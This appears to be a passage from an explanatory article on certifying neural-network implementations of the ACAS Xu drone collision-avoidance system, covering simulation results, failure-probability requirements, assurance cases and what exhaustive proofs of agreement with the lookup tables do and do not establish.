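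An autopilot would remove most of the delay but not every problem. Stroeve and colleagues found that faster responses can cause the back-and-forth turning already seen with ACAS Xu's guidance for staying well clear of traffic. In one encounter, two drones eventually got past each other with delays of about 14.5 seconds, but not with delays of about 4.5. Sensor errors broke this deadlock in three of ten runs.

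Another test simulated 36 encounters between drones on collision courses at 80 knots, with both pilots following only the horizontal collision advisories. Without sensor errors, the aircraft always stayed at least 1,250 feet apart horizontally or 250 feet vertically. With sensor errors, at least one of 360 runs ended in a near mid-air collision. The simulations used the standard's tables, so a network that copied those tables perfectly would have produced the same advisories.

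### What the safety assessment requires

Engineers work out how reliable a function has to be from the consequences of its failure. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, describe the usual process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. List the aircraft's functions and the ways each could fail.
2. Classify each failure by its effect, from catastrophic to none.
3. Give each failure a maximum probability per flight hour, and give the components that could cause it a development assurance level.
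4. Choose an architecture that meets these limits, with backups or monitors where one component is not enough.

For large airliners, the probability of failure per flight hour is usually limited to one in a billion for catastrophic failures, one in 10 million for hazardous failures and one in 100,000 for major failures. The limits for uncrewed aircraft depend on their size and use.

The same network can need different assurance levels in different systems. Luettig and colleagues assess a network that identifies devices plugged into an aircraft computer. Getting the colour of a light wrong has no effect on safety, but if the network identifies another device as a light, the computer could start a fire. They place this identification method at level D for cabin lighting and level A for emergency lighting.

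A fault that stops ACAS Xu from issuing advisories is dangerous only if another aircraft is on a collision course, whereas a wrong advisory can cause a collision between aircraft that would otherwise have missed each other. Assessors would normally treat these as separate failures. A network can contribute to both, since a mistaken "clear of conflict" has much the same effect as no advisory.

A proved property does not convert directly into a failure probability. Let X be the set of states that a proof covers. The probability p that the system fails in a dangerous encounter is

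p = P(state outside X) · q + P(state inside X) · r,

where q and r are the probabilities of failure outside and inside X. Suppose that one encounter in 1,000 falls outside X and the system fails in half of those. Inside X, late responses, sensor errors and hardware faults defeat it 1% of the time. Then p is about 0.0105, and nearly all of it comes from failures inside X that have nothing to do with the network. The proof removes wrong advisories from r, but it supplies none of the three numbers. To get a rate per flight hour, engineers also need to know how often dangerous encounters occur.

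DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to ordinary software developed to a given level either, and regulators accept compliance with the level instead. An applicant could ask for similar treatment of a proved network, but the regulator would first have to agree which objectives the proof satisfies.

In their NASA report, Agogino and colleagues say that the performance metrics of learned models, such as test scores, do not readily relate to safety objectives. They describe a partial solution for classifiers, in which engineers measure how often the network confuses each answer with another and put those rates into a probabilistic model of the whole system. Engineers still need data to show that the rates will hold in service.

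### Assurance cases for learned components

An assurance case sets out the steps from evidence to a safety claim, so that a reviewer can challenge each one. In 2022 Christophe Gabreau and four colleagues published one for the hybrid ACAS Xu controller in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*. All five had worked on the 2021 safety-net design. Their case is meant to show conformity with the machine-learning standard that the joint EUROCAE and SAE working group was drafting, which is a narrower conclusion than that the aircraft will stay apart.

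Christensen and colleagues report that the case uses Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram in which claims branch into subclaims until evidence supports each one. Separate boxes record context and assumptions. Gabreau and colleagues built the argument from reusable templates called patterns, which they filled in for ACAS Xu with results from the development process. Formal verification and performance measurements support the claims about generalisation. The central step is to take the lookup table as the formal specification, so exact agreement with it amounts to exhaustive verification against requirements.

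This step is sound if the table is the right specification, but no result about the network can show that it is. Gabreau and colleagues also warn that they interpreted an unfinished draft and that parts of the argument may have to change. The standard's first edition will not cover level B systems, so even a complete case for conformity would not settle whether such a system should be approved.

NASA's 2024 report is closer to a checklist. Agogino and colleagues group the necessary evidence under six headings: the system and its operating context, requirements, data, performance, architecture and verification. They focus on networks that are trained offline by supervised learning and do not change in service, which is true of the ACAS Xu networks.

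They also recommend using formal methods to check the requirements themselves. A set of requirements is "realizable" if, for every possible input, some output satisfies all of them. The ACAS Xu requirements could fail this test if they required a network both to match the standard's tables and to satisfy all the 2017 properties, because the tables violate some of those properties in certain states. An applicant who ran the check would find the conflict before training anything.

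The Overarching Properties, which a working group developed with NASA and the FAA, leave the applicant more freedom. The applicant has to argue for three properties by whatever method suits the product. Luettig and colleagues give the definitions, which amount to the following for the hybrid controller:

- **Intent** means that the defined behaviour is the behaviour people actually want. This concerns the quality of the table.
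- **Correctness** means that the implementation matches the defined behaviour under foreseeable operating conditions. Proofs of agreement contribute most here.
- **Innocuity** means that any part of the implementation not required by the defined behaviour has no unacceptable impact. A network normally makes this hard to show, because nobody can say which weights are necessary. If the table defines the advisory for every rounded state, a complete check leaves no room for an unintended advisory, although the code could still run too slowly or interfere with other software.

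Luettig and colleagues applied the Overarching Properties to their device detector and found several "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a step in the argument. A drawback of the freedom to choose the method is that the regulator has to assess each argument on its own merits.

### An argument for a network with a safety net

The safety argument here is for a future ACAS Xu that uses the standard's tables and the design of Christensen and colleagues, in which networks receive rounded states and a safety net corrects their mistakes. Its top claim is that, under the stated operating conditions, collision avoidance fails no more often than the safety assessment allows. The table shows the main kind of support each subclaim would have.

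| | Subclaim | Support | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Encounters stay within the stated operating conditions | Reviewed | Intruders that are faster than the limit or that the sensors cannot detect |
| B | Estimates of the intruder's state are accurate enough | Tested | Sensor errors that are larger or last longer than in the tests |
| C | The table's advisories prevent enough collisions | Tested | Drones that meet traffic differently from the crewed aircraft in the simulations |
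| D | The network and safety net match the table for every rounded state | Proved, by checking every state | A later change to the weights, table or grid |
| E | The flight computer gives the same advisories | Proved, by repeating the check on that computer | A different processor or compiler in the delivered unit |
| F | Averaging, online costs, coordination and extra intruders lead to the same advisory as with the table | Assumed | Wrong or missing scores |
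| G | The other aircraft manoeuvres compatibly | Assumed | A lost message, or a crew that follows air traffic control instead |
| H | The pilot responds in time | Tested | Pilots who respond late or ignore repeated turn advisories |
| I | Hardware faults are rare enough | Reviewed, by fault analysis | One fault that disables several parts at once |

The argument fails at F because the final networks of Christensen and colleagues learned only which advisory is best, so they have no meaningful scores to average or combine.

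Networks that reproduce every score to within ε of the table's could repair this step. The limit that holds for weighted averages also holds after the later steps. Adding the same online cost to both sides does not change the difference, and the worst score across several intruders stays within ε because

if |aᵢ − bᵢ| ≤ ε for every intruder i, then |min aᵢ − min bᵢ| ≤ ε.

The system therefore issues the table's advisory whenever the best final score leads by more than 2ε, even after a coordination message has ruled out some advisories. For near-ties, engineers would still have to show that either advisory is acceptable. With that addition, most of F would be proved rather than assumed.

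D also depends on whether the horizontal tables use the nearest grid point, as Boniol and colleagues describe. But Katz and colleagues write that ACAS X interpolates between grid points. If it does so for the horizontal tables, the check would prove agreement with a different specification. An applicant can settle this by reading the standard's algorithms.

Some of the other subclaims can become more certain only once the system is in service. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report whenever they advise a manoeuvre, and an existing programme collects the TCAS reports along with surveillance data on nearby aircraft. Similar records for ACAS Xu would show how quickly pilots respond and how often other aircraft manoeuvre incompatibly, but they could be collected only after approval.

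### How much work the proofs save

Christensen and colleagues argue that their exhaustive check makes a separate verification campaign after training unnecessary. For the network itself, the check does save work. Engineers would need about 3 million random tests without an error to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one state in a million has the wrong advisory. That is more tests than there are states in the HCAS grid (2.15 million), and two of those states could still be wrong.

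An applicant saves more by reusing evidence about the table. The ACAS X designers spent 15 months alternately running simulations and adjusting the logic. If a neural version always issues the table's advisory, the applicant can rely on the table's simulations and flight tests instead of repeating them. Agreement in 99% of states would not justify this, because the remaining 1% could include the most dangerous encounters.

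A sceptic would reply that the network was already the easiest part to verify, because it is small and completely specified, and a computer can check every case. Real accidents often have other causes. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with its TCAS advisory. When an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, TCAS performed as intended, according to Katz and colleagues. In the ACAS Xu trials, pilots did not comply with 6% of initial turn advisories, whereas the HCAS networks were wrong in only 0.35% of states even without a safety net. These percentages measure different things, but they suggest that further work on the network's top advisory would prevent few more collisions.

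The sceptic's examples come from systems whose logic had already been extensively validated. A neural replacement could add failures of its own, as it may have done in the encounter where the public networks steered a drone into the path of a jet. An applicant therefore has to prove that the network agrees with the table before the table's evidence can count. After that, engineers would gain more from proving a limit on the score errors and finding out why pilots stop following repeated turn advisories than from proving more properties of single advisories.
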